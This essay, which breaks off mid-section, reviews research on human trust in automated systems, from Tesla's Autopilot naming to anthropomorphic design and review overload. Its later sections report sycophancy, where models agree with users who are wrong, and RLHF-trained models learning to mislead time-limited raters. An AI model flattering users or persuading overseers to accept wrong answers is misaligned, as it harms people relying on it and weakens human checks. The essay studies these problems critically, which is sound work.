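The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Autopilot from 2021 to April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten.

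NHTSA blamed a mismatch between how much Autopilot let drivers do and how little it did to keep them engaged. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and then switching its steering off, which could discourage them from intervening. In competitors' cars, drivers could adjust the steering and the assistance would resume by itself. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to overestimate what the system could do, whereas other carmakers used words like "assist". In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update with stronger warnings, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry in April 2024 because updated cars were still crashing.

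California challenged the names directly. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) describes the case brought in November 2023 by the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing had described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then or when the department ruled in December 2025.

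Tesla replied that the department had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla had also argued that the names were protected speech. The administrative law judge was unconvinced. He accused Tesla of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars. The department accepted his findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot or lose its dealer licence for a month.

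California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced in February that Tesla had complied and stopped using the name "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla had already renamed its other driver-assistance feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The results in court are mixed. In August 2025, the jury in the Florida case over the death of Naibel Benavides Leon ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely at fault. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system, and the company said no car could have prevented the crash. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported a September settlement, which leaves open whether the name misled anyone.

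In October, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The ruling was narrow. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that every customer in the group had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling makes collective claims harder to bring, but it doesn't clear Tesla's product names of being misleading.

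### How much of the harm came from the name

None of these proceedings measured how many crashes the name caused. Autopilot differed from its competitors in how it monitored drivers and how it steered, as well as in its name. McGee believed his car would brake for him, but he could have got that idea from the name, from advertising or from many trips on which it did brake.

The best evidence on the name alone is a survey of more than 2,000 drivers that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published in 2019. The survey named five driver-assistance systems but not their makers. Forty-eight percent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other four names. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others. A name can evidently create a false belief,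 but the survey can't show how long that belief lasts once someone owns the car and has to respond to its warnings.

An experiment could separate the causes by varying the name and the monitoring independently. Suppose drivers in a simulator met 100 hazards that the system failed to handle, and missed this many of them:

| | Weak monitoring | Strong monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | 12 | 4 |
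| "Driving Assist" | 8 | 3 |

On real roads, an investigator might be able to compare only the top left cell with the bottom right one. Those cells differ by 9 missed hazards, but comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each cause. All four cells together show that better monitoring prevents 5 to 8 misses and a better name prevents 1 to 4. If the real figures were similar, most of the engineering budget should go to monitoring, but changing the name would still be worthwhile because it costs so little.

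The name "Full Self-Driving" is inaccurate for a car that needs a driver, however much or little it contributed to the crashes. Adding "(Supervised)" makes the name more accurate, but "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving". A developer can test a name as the insurance researchers did, by showing it to people who know nothing else about the product and asking what they would feel safe doing. For a hospital tool, "Second Reader" implies that a clinician also reads the scan, while "AutoDiagnose" implies that she doesn't need to.

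A human first name makes no claim about performance, so it's harder to call false, but it may still affect trust. In 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car or the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the last version most, on behavioural and physiological measures as well as questionnaires. The name, gender and voice always came together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Before giving a human name to a car that needed supervision, I would want evidence that drivers would still catch its errors.

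### Human-like appearance

Making a robot look more human generally makes people like it more, at least up to a point. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 131 ratings of robots from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. Liking rose as robots went from barely human-like to moderately so. The "uncanny valley" is the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 conjecture that liking drops sharply when a machine looks almost but not quite human. Too few of the studies used very human-like robots to test for this drop.

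People can like a robot without trusting it, and liking or trusting it may not improve their work. In 2021, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch pooled 187 effect sizes from 78 studies of human-like robot design, with about 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot. The researchers found no positive effect on task performance, perceived safety or empathy when they analysed those outcomes individually. The benefits were consistent only for robots in social roles. Task performance is what matters to someone supervising a warehouse robot, so these findings provide little reason to give that robot a face.

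For trust specifically, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and divided human-likeness into appearance, movement, voice and personality. Overall, human-like features had a moderate positive correlation with trust, as did movement, voice and personality taken separately. The associations varied with the setting:

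- Overall human-likeness and appearance mattered more for agents without a physical body than for robots.
- They also mattered more when people took part remotely than when they met the agent in person.
- Appearance and personality mattered more outside organisational workplaces, whereas voice mattered more inside them.

A company that buys an AI tool for its staff might therefore test the voice before the avatar. The difference between remote and on-site studies also suggests caution about online experiments. Someone who sees a picture for two minutes has little except appearance to go on, and doesn't see the mistakes they would notice after working with the system for a month.

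The evidence on eeriness is less consistent. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust or related outcomes, such as willingness to take an agent's advice. Of the 41 that tested the connection, 17 reported a direct effect and 24 reported an indirect or conditional one, with ten studies counted in both groups. Another ten reported no effect. Seven studies outside the 41 had failed to produce an uncanny valley.

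In one of the stronger studies in the review, Maya Mathur and David Reichling showed people photographs of robot faces and asked how much of a stake of up to $100 they would entrust to each robot. People entrusted less to the almost-human faces they disliked. In another study, 255 people rated robot faces. Younger and middle-aged adults trusted near-human faces less, but people over 60 trusted robots more the more human they looked. An almost-human avatar might therefore put off a hospital's younger clinicians and reassure its older patients.

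Of the 53 studies Alipour and colleagues reviewed, 46 relied only on self-reports, and none measured trust through behaviour while people interacted with an agent in real time. They also describe an experiment by Philipp Kulms and Stefan Kopp in which people reported more trust in a more human-like adviser, but whether they took its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. This is only partly reassuring, because participants could judge the quality of that advice, which a user facing a plausible wrong answer often can't do.

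Making a system slightly eerie is a poor way to keep its supervisors alert, because they would distrust it for a reason unrelated to its errors and doubt its right outputs as much as its wrong ones. A plain design is better. If a team wants a face for some other purpose, the face should pass the error test first.

### Spoken answers

A voice changes how people judge information even when the words stay the same. In 2024, Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use what looked like a language model. It answered either in text alone or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People who also heard the answers saw the system as more human and rated its information as more accurate. Saying "I" also raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk, but only in one of the contexts tested.

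The higher accuracy ratings are worrying for supervision, because speech added no evidence that the answers were right. But the experiment didn't measure whether participants checked the answers, and the system only imitated a language model.

More realistic robot voices don't seem to unsettle people the way almost-human faces sometimes do. In a 2022 experiment, Simon Schreibelmayr and Martina Mara played one of five robot voices to each of 165 people. People rated the most realistic voice the most pleasant and the least eerie, and they were more likely to give it a name like "Julia" than one like "T380". Since current assistants can sound very human, a developer can't count on discomfort to keep users wary.

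In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could worsen misplaced trust. It also reported that some testers had talked to the model as if they had a bond with it. In the longest experiment on the subject, in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice, or with an engaging voice. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. So a livelier voice isn't necessarily more harmful, at least for loneliness and dependence. The experiment didn't test whether people believe a wrong answer more readily when they hear it in a lively voice.

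Speech is also harder to check than text. A listener can't glance back at a figure, compare two sentences or open a source in the middle of a reply. A nurse who hears "fifteen milligrams" has to remember it while the voice moves on to the next drug. When a supervising user needs her hands free, the product can speak a short answer and put the full text, with its sources, on a screen. When a mistake could be dangerous, as with a dose, it can wait for her to read the number back.

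Using "I" is a smaller choice and sometimes a useful one, since "I'm not sure" made people more careful in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedges. First-person claims are a problem when they describe things that didn't happen. For example, "I've looked at thousands of cases like yours" suggests that the system has had a career in medicine.

### Warmth that makes a model less accurate

So far, changing the system's manner has not changed its outputs. With a language model it may, because the same training shapes both what the model writes and how it writes it.

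Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 model responses from real conversations more warmly without changing the facts or meaning. They trained each model on the rewritten responses, then compared it with the original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

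The warm models got more answers wrong on every test, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average for plain questions was 7.4, which is the safer figure to plan with. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
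|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows come from several analyses, so small differences between them mean little. But the larger pattern is a problem for supervised work. A tired doctor who types "I feel awful about this patient, and I think it's just a virus" has expressed both an emotion and a possibly wrong belief. A warm model is less likely to disagree with her when she most needs it to.

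Warmth itself, rather than the extra training, seems to cause the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. Shorter answers explained little of the gap. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who reran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

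Simply instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects, although one model still lost up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs. All five models are now old. Better training may avoid the trade-off, and the researchers suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. A developer can check for the trade-off by comparing versions with and without the added warmth on the product's own tasks, including emotional messages and mistaken guesses from users.

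For a supervising user, the loss of accuracy comes on top of any loss of checking. Suppose a tool gets 12 percent of its outputs wrong and warmth training adds 7.4 points. With the catch rates from the earlier example of a friendlier manner, the undetected error rate would be:

| | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tone | 12.0% | 48% | 6.2% |
| Warm tone, same checking | 19.4% | 48% | 10.1% |
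| Warm tone, less checking | 19.4% | 32% | 13.2% |

Most of the damage in this example happens before the user becomes less vigilant. A seeded-error test that showed both groups the same outputs would miss this damage, so the developer also has to measure the new version's error rate.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is agreeing with users too readily or praising them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy about people's conduct rather than about facts. Across 11 leading models, the AI approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. One set of 2,000 queries used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases.

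They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that took their side or did not. Those with the flattering model were more convinced that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or put things right, by about half a point. They also trusted the model more, rating its competence and its integrity each about 0.4 points higher, and were more inclined to use it again.

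A developer who watches trust scores would see this as an improvement. The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They had the other model disapprove of what people had done, because readers tended to take neutral replies for approval, so some of the gap in trust may come from people's dislike of criticism.

Friendly wording alone had much less effect. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied the reply's style separately from its verdict, making the style either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and hardly any on trust. These results and those on warmth training suggest that a pleasant tone is fairly harmless as long as the content stays the same, but that training a model to sound kind may also make it more likely to agree with users.

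Labelling replies as AI-written gave people little protection against flattery. They trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but it swayed their judgement just as much. Some participants described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Telling users that they are talking to an AI therefore does not solve the problem, and a general reminder that AI can flatter may not either.

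These experiments concern quarrels between people, but flattery would be worse in a model used for a second opinion. Suppose a radiologist misreads 10 scans in 100, and a model working independently would contradict her on 8 of those. If the model is given her reading first and agrees with half of the mistakes it would have caught, it will contradict her on only 4, and each false agreement will make her more confident. The hospital can prevent this by recording her reading without passing it to the model. It should also refuse any tone that makes the model less likely to disagree with her, even if the staff like it. Training on human approval can also produce flattery by itself, but that is a separate problem.

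### Dishonest anthropomorphism

In 2017 the law professor Margot Kaminski and three roboticists argued for "honest anthropomorphism" in robots, meaning that any impression a robot's human-like features give of what it can see or do should be true. The typical violation is a home robot that closes its eyes while another camera keeps recording. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger developed the idea in a 2019 paper on "dishonest anthropomorphism", which classified the ways such features can mislead people and the resulting harms.

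The idea also applies to software. A support chatbot that writes "I've been thinking about your case" between messages implies attention it hasn't given. An AI legal assistant with a grey-haired avatar and a slow, grave voice implies experience. These features affect the user's feelings, as displays of regret in some apologies do, but give her no information about the next answer.

The philosopher John Danaher thinks critics of robot deception often object to the wrong kind. In a 2020 paper, he distinguished false statements about the outside world from signals of an inner state the robot doesn't have and from signals that hide something it does have. He argued that a robot that consistently acts as if it cares, and conceals nothing, isn't really deceiving anyone, because we also judge other people's feelings by their behaviour. He most strongly criticised hidden capacities, such as a camera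 that keeps recording, which he called a form of betrayal.

Danaher is persuasive about companionship. If someone knows what her companion robot is and it treats her kindly every day, it isn't obvious that she has made a mistake. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey reply that people can form false beliefs even if no designer meant to deceive them, so we should look at what users come to believe, as in the truth test.

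But a supervising user can be harmed without believing anything false. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues showed that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers, even though they know that computers have no feelings. A clinician may know that her assistant can't be offended and still find it awkward to keep overruling its friendly voice. The concept of dishonest anthropomorphism is too narrow to cover her case, so the error test is needed as well.

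### Accessibility and adoption

Human-like design also has benefits that a test of errors won't measure. Someone who can't see a screen, read well or use a keyboard may need speech to use a system at all. Removing the voice to make users more sceptical would make the system unusable for this person. An ordinary conversation is also easier for a newcomer than a page of menus.

Accessibility does not always require a realistic human voice, though. Many experienced screen-reader users choose a plainly synthetic one because it stays clear at very high speeds. They need to control the speed, repeat passages easily, and reach the sources by ear. A blind clinician needs to check an answer as well as hear it, so a robotic voice that can repeat the dose on command is more useful to her than a lifelike one with no way to jump back to it.

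A developer may reasonably aim to increase adoption when people undertrust a system that would help them. If elderly patients ignore a plain medication reminder but respond to one with a friendly face, the face may prevent missed doses. Roesler and her colleagues found that human-like features help consistently in social roles, which gives this some support. It is also the pharmacist's job, not the patient's, to catch the reminder's errors, and she can check its schedule from a plain list.

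Many products have both kinds of user and can give them different interfaces. When the same person fills both roles, the developer can keep the pleasant features for greetings, navigation and small talk, and show the outputs that need checking in plain text. If users still catch fewer errors with the friendly version, the developer should offer it only to people who need it to use the product, and give them extra help with checking.

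## Training users, easing their workload and adapting to them

A developer can also leave the system as it is and change what the user knows, how much she has to check or when she sees the answer. The right choice depends on where her trust comes from. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and sorted its sources into three layers:

- Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality.
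- Situational trust depends on the setting and the person's state at the time, including workload, risk and mood.
- Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the system and seen it do.

Developers can hardly change users' dispositions, but they affect workload through how much output they send and how fast, and learned trust through instruction and practice. The right remedy depends on which factor is causing the problem. Training won't help a radiologist who accepts doubtful readings because she is exhausted, and a lighter shift may not help if she has learned to stop checking after a month of correct readings.

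### Personality

Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled 26 studies with 1,611 people. They measured acceptance, which includes trust but also enjoyment, ease of use and willingness to use the robot. Extraversion (r = 0.25), openness (0.24) and agreeableness (0.20) were each associated with greater acceptance. Even extraversion accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in acceptance. The researchers also found signs that positive results were more likely to be published.

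Neuroticism (0.03) and conscientiousness (−0.02) showed no clear relationship with trust. Managers would probably most like to know about a checker's conscientiousness, but the conscientiousness estimate comes from five studies with 123 people. Its interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a strong effect in either direction is possible.

People can also accept a machine and still check its output. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) links openness and extraversion to more critical thinking about AI output, which predicted more frequent verification. A hospital that turned away extraverts as too trusting might therefore lose some of the people more likely to check the machine's output.

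### Practice with failures, and statements of limits

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that got 10, 30 or 50 percent of them wrong. More errors led people to use the AI less, but errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. People can use a system less without getting better at catching its mistakes.

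In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all of it. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that instructions alone don't prevent automation bias.

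Telling users about an AI's specific weaknesses can also help. In 2023, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong told people how an AI performed on particular kinds of cases in three tasks, including spotting fake reviews. These descriptions could improve the accuracy of the person and AI together, because people recognised more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was strong.

A general notice that AI makes mistakes offers no such guidance. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked 1,503 American adults to highlight what they liked and disliked in possible product messages. Participants disliked general warnings and preferred guidance to check the results. Their preferences don't show which message would make them check, but "Compare handwritten doses with the chart" at least tells a nurse what to do.

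Training should probably aim to improve users' skill at judging outputs. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to evaluate its output reported more. Both findings rest on self-reports, and people who are confident in their ability to evaluate output may still do it badly.

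People who know the job well can still misjudge the AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors who saw only the AI's label got 21 percent of questions wrong when the AI was right, compared with 13 percent for online participants. Experts may therefore need to practise on cases the AI gets right as much as on cases it gets wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them. One required people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a substitute for it. The simulated AI identified the right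 ingredient 75 percent of the time. These are the results for the first choice, with the three designs combined:

| | AI advice shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs hardly changed overall accuracy. People gained 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so they must have lost about 5 points on the rest. If the AI erred only 5 percent of the time, the same effects would add 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 points to overall accuracy and subtract 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if a mistake that starts with the AI did more than five times as much harm as one the user introduces. That could easily be true if the AI is screening for tumours, but is unlikely if it is checking punctuation.

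People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and willingness to use, though those two differences could be due to chance. Across all designs, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A developer who chose the interface with the highest satisfaction score could therefore reject the one that helps users catch the most errors.

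Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. This holds for the full task of choosing both ingredients, but on the first choice alone the two groups gained nearly the same amount, 21 and 17 points.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. The waiting design also displayed "AI is processing the image" when none was, which would fail the truth test in a real product. An honest version could ask the user to spend 30 seconds forming her own view.

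Cognitive forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks, and one forcing design reduced over-reliance without adding mental effort.

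When an AI's output is long, the user should write down something shorter than a full answer before seeing it. A clinician can write down a diagnosis in seconds, but a programmer would take too long to write 400 lines of code before reviewing the AI's version. She can instead list which files the change should touch and what could break, then compare her list with what the AI did.

### When output outgrows the time to check it

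Suppose a team has time to check 200 outputs a week and recognises 80 percent of the errors in the outputs it checks. If the system produces 200 outputs with 10 errors, the team misses 2. If the system produces 400 outputs with 20 errors and the team checks 200 at random, the team catches 8 errors and misses 12. Undetected errors have risen sixfold, although the system is as reliable as before and nobody trusts it more.

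*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the team accepts) per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
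|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were 310 after it, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading of good code, but reviewers seem to have been running out of time.

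The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the harm may have been something this measure misses, such as code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out slower damage. They studied only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets.

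Adding AI reviewers may not ease human reviewers' workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI for review still had difficulty keeping up. Interviews suggested that a heavy workload leads people to adopt AI review, so the survey's correlations can't show whether it helps them once they adopt it.

Unchecked use is common outside programming too. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*), reports that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The 66 percent includes 24 percent who said they did this "rarely", which leaves 42 percent who did it sometimes or more often. The survey doesn't show how much was at stake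 when output went unchecked, or whether the output was wrong. Respondents may also have under-reported the habit out of shame, and their answers date from around the end of 2024.

Workers under more strain reported more complacent use (r = 0.31). Trust in AI predicted less critical engagement, and knowledge of AI predicted more. None of these links establishes cause, but the link between strain and complacent use is consistent with the arithmetic above.

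Pacing is the most direct remedy. A coding agent could stop opening pull requests once ten are waiting, or split a large change into parts that someone can read in one sitting. Managers can set aside time only for checking, since people in Parasuraman's flight simulation caught failures very well when monitoring was their only task. These measures give up some of the speed the company bought the system for. If the company won't accept that, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, which is better than leaving the choice to tired reviewers.

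### Adapting to one user's trust

Users differ, and the same user changes from hour to hour, so a fixed design will slow some people needlessly and leave others too relaxed. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested an assistant that adapts to the individual. Lay people each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

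Doctors' trust in the AI affected their next decision. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

In the adaptive version, the assistant argued for its answer when the user's trust was below 5 and gave reasons it might be wrong when trust was above 8. The supporting arguments reduced wrongful rejections by 13 to 31 percent, and the counter-arguments reduced wrongful acceptance by 10 to 23 percent. Decisions improved in both cases. Giving the same arguments every time generally worked less well. A forced ten-second pause also helped when trust was high, but a false "AI is thinking" message did not help when trust was low.

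Each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. Everyone learned the right answer immediately, which rarely happens at work. The assistant also relied on people reporting their trust after every problem, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately estimate it from behaviour alone.

The fixed thresholds are also a weakness. A trust score of 9 was probably too high for the simulated AI, which was right about 71 percent of the time, but it might suit a system that is right 95 percent of the time. The threshold should depend on the system's record for that kind of case. The counter-arguments also have to be real reasons for doubt, because inventing them would amount to lying about the error rate.

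The same methods can also find out what makes each user stop objecting. For example, software might try several cues on a clerk and keep the one with the best score. In this example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. When the clerk rejects an output, she corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

| Cue | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Total accepted | Right final decisions |
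|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 855 | 60 | 915 | 895 |
| Counter-argument | 846 | 30 | 876 | 916 |
| Praise for the clerk | 882 | 95 | 977 | 887 |

The software keeps the counter-argument if it is scored on how often the final decisions are right, but it keeps the praise if it is scored on how often the clerk accepts its suggestions, and the clerk then accepts nearly every error. The two programs could be identical except for the line that defines the score. A vendor may choose acceptance without meaning any harm, because the log records every click, while the right answers are hard to collect.

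Helping a user therefore differs from wearing down her resistance mainly in the objective. The clerk should also know that the software estimates her trust and what it changes as a result, and she should be able to see and dispute the estimate.

The hospital or company that answers for the errors should set the target, rather than the vendor. It should decide how many errors may get through and how many needless overrides it will tolerate, ideally after hearing from the people who bear the risk. Even when the right party sets a target and announces it openly, the target can still be a bad one. For example, a hospital might tell its staff that the software will steer them towards accepting 98 percent of readings, but the plan will still hurt patients.

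### Choosing, paying and training people to approve

An organisation that can't change people's dispositions can still select for them. A manager under pressure to make a new system look good might give the checking to the staff who complain least. Acceptance would rise without any change to the system, and the trial would probably be reported as a success. Choosing habitual sceptics would make acceptance too low, as the tutors' needless rejections suggest. Personality tests are a poor way to select staff, since Srinivasan and Thomason cite studies in which people's general readiness to trust did not predict how much they relied on an AI. A short trial with planted errors measures how well people check, provided it counts needless overrides as well as errors caught.

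Pay can undo the benefit of choosing good reviewers. If a reviewer earns a bonus for clearing 60 cases a day, each careful check costs her money. The software company's target had a milder effect. It counted merged changes, so a reviewer who stopped a bad one lowered the count. Alongside output targets, He and colleagues suggest setting targets for the coverage and depth of review. Paying reviewers only for the errors they catch would encourage them to object to everything, since that is the easiest way to catch every error.

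Training meant to raise acceptance is legitimate when people are rejecting a system with a good record and the training shows them that record. It becomes a problem when the course shows only successes and the organisers judge it by how many people use the tool afterwards. Good training should lead users to accept more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones. If they accept more of both, the course has only made them less willing to object.

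Even well-meant training can have that effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which some management consultants received training in writing prompts. The experiment included a business problem on which GPT-4's output tended to mislead people. About 84 percent of consultants got it right without AI, 70 percent with AI but no training, and 60 percent with both AI and training.

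## How training on human approval changes trust unintentionally

Reviewers approve more when their employer rewards them for clearing cases. When they review a language model's answers, their approvals also train the model, so a style that gets past tired reviewers can become part of how the model writes, even though no designer chose it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

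1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to predict those choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, developers commonly assume that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

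When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being the one a rater prefers. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. The reward model learns whatever features predict raters' choices, so if raters tend to pick the longer answer when they can't tell which is right, the model learns to give longer answers higher scores.

Companies usually combine several rewards. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among OpenAI's criteria, and explains that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

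Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct from whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and from how an automated stand-in for that person scores it. Developers want correct answers, but in preference training they optimise the automated score. That score is connected to correctness only through the judgement of the rater, who is the supervising user here, so a model that gets better at winning the rater's trust weakens the check on its own training.

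### What a rise in approval can hide

Let a be the share of answers that are right, h the share of right answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = a × h + (1 − a) × f

| Model | a | h | f | Approval | Wrong and approved, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% | 9% |
| More convincing | 70% | 90% | 60% | 81% | 18% |
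| More accurate | 85% | 90% | 30% | 81% | 4.5% |
| Less accurate, very convincing | 60% | 90% | 70% | 82% | 28% |

Raters approve of the more convincing model and the more accurate one equally, although they miss four times as many errors from the more convincing one. They give the highest approval to the model in the last row, which is the worst of the four.

Persuading raters to accept wrong answers also weakens the incentive to be right. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds h − f points of approval, where h and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that raters accept. That gain starts at 0.6 points and falls to 0.3 once raters accept 60 percent of wrong answers.

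### An experiment with time-limited raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In a reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a coding model of similar size solved algorithmic problems. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

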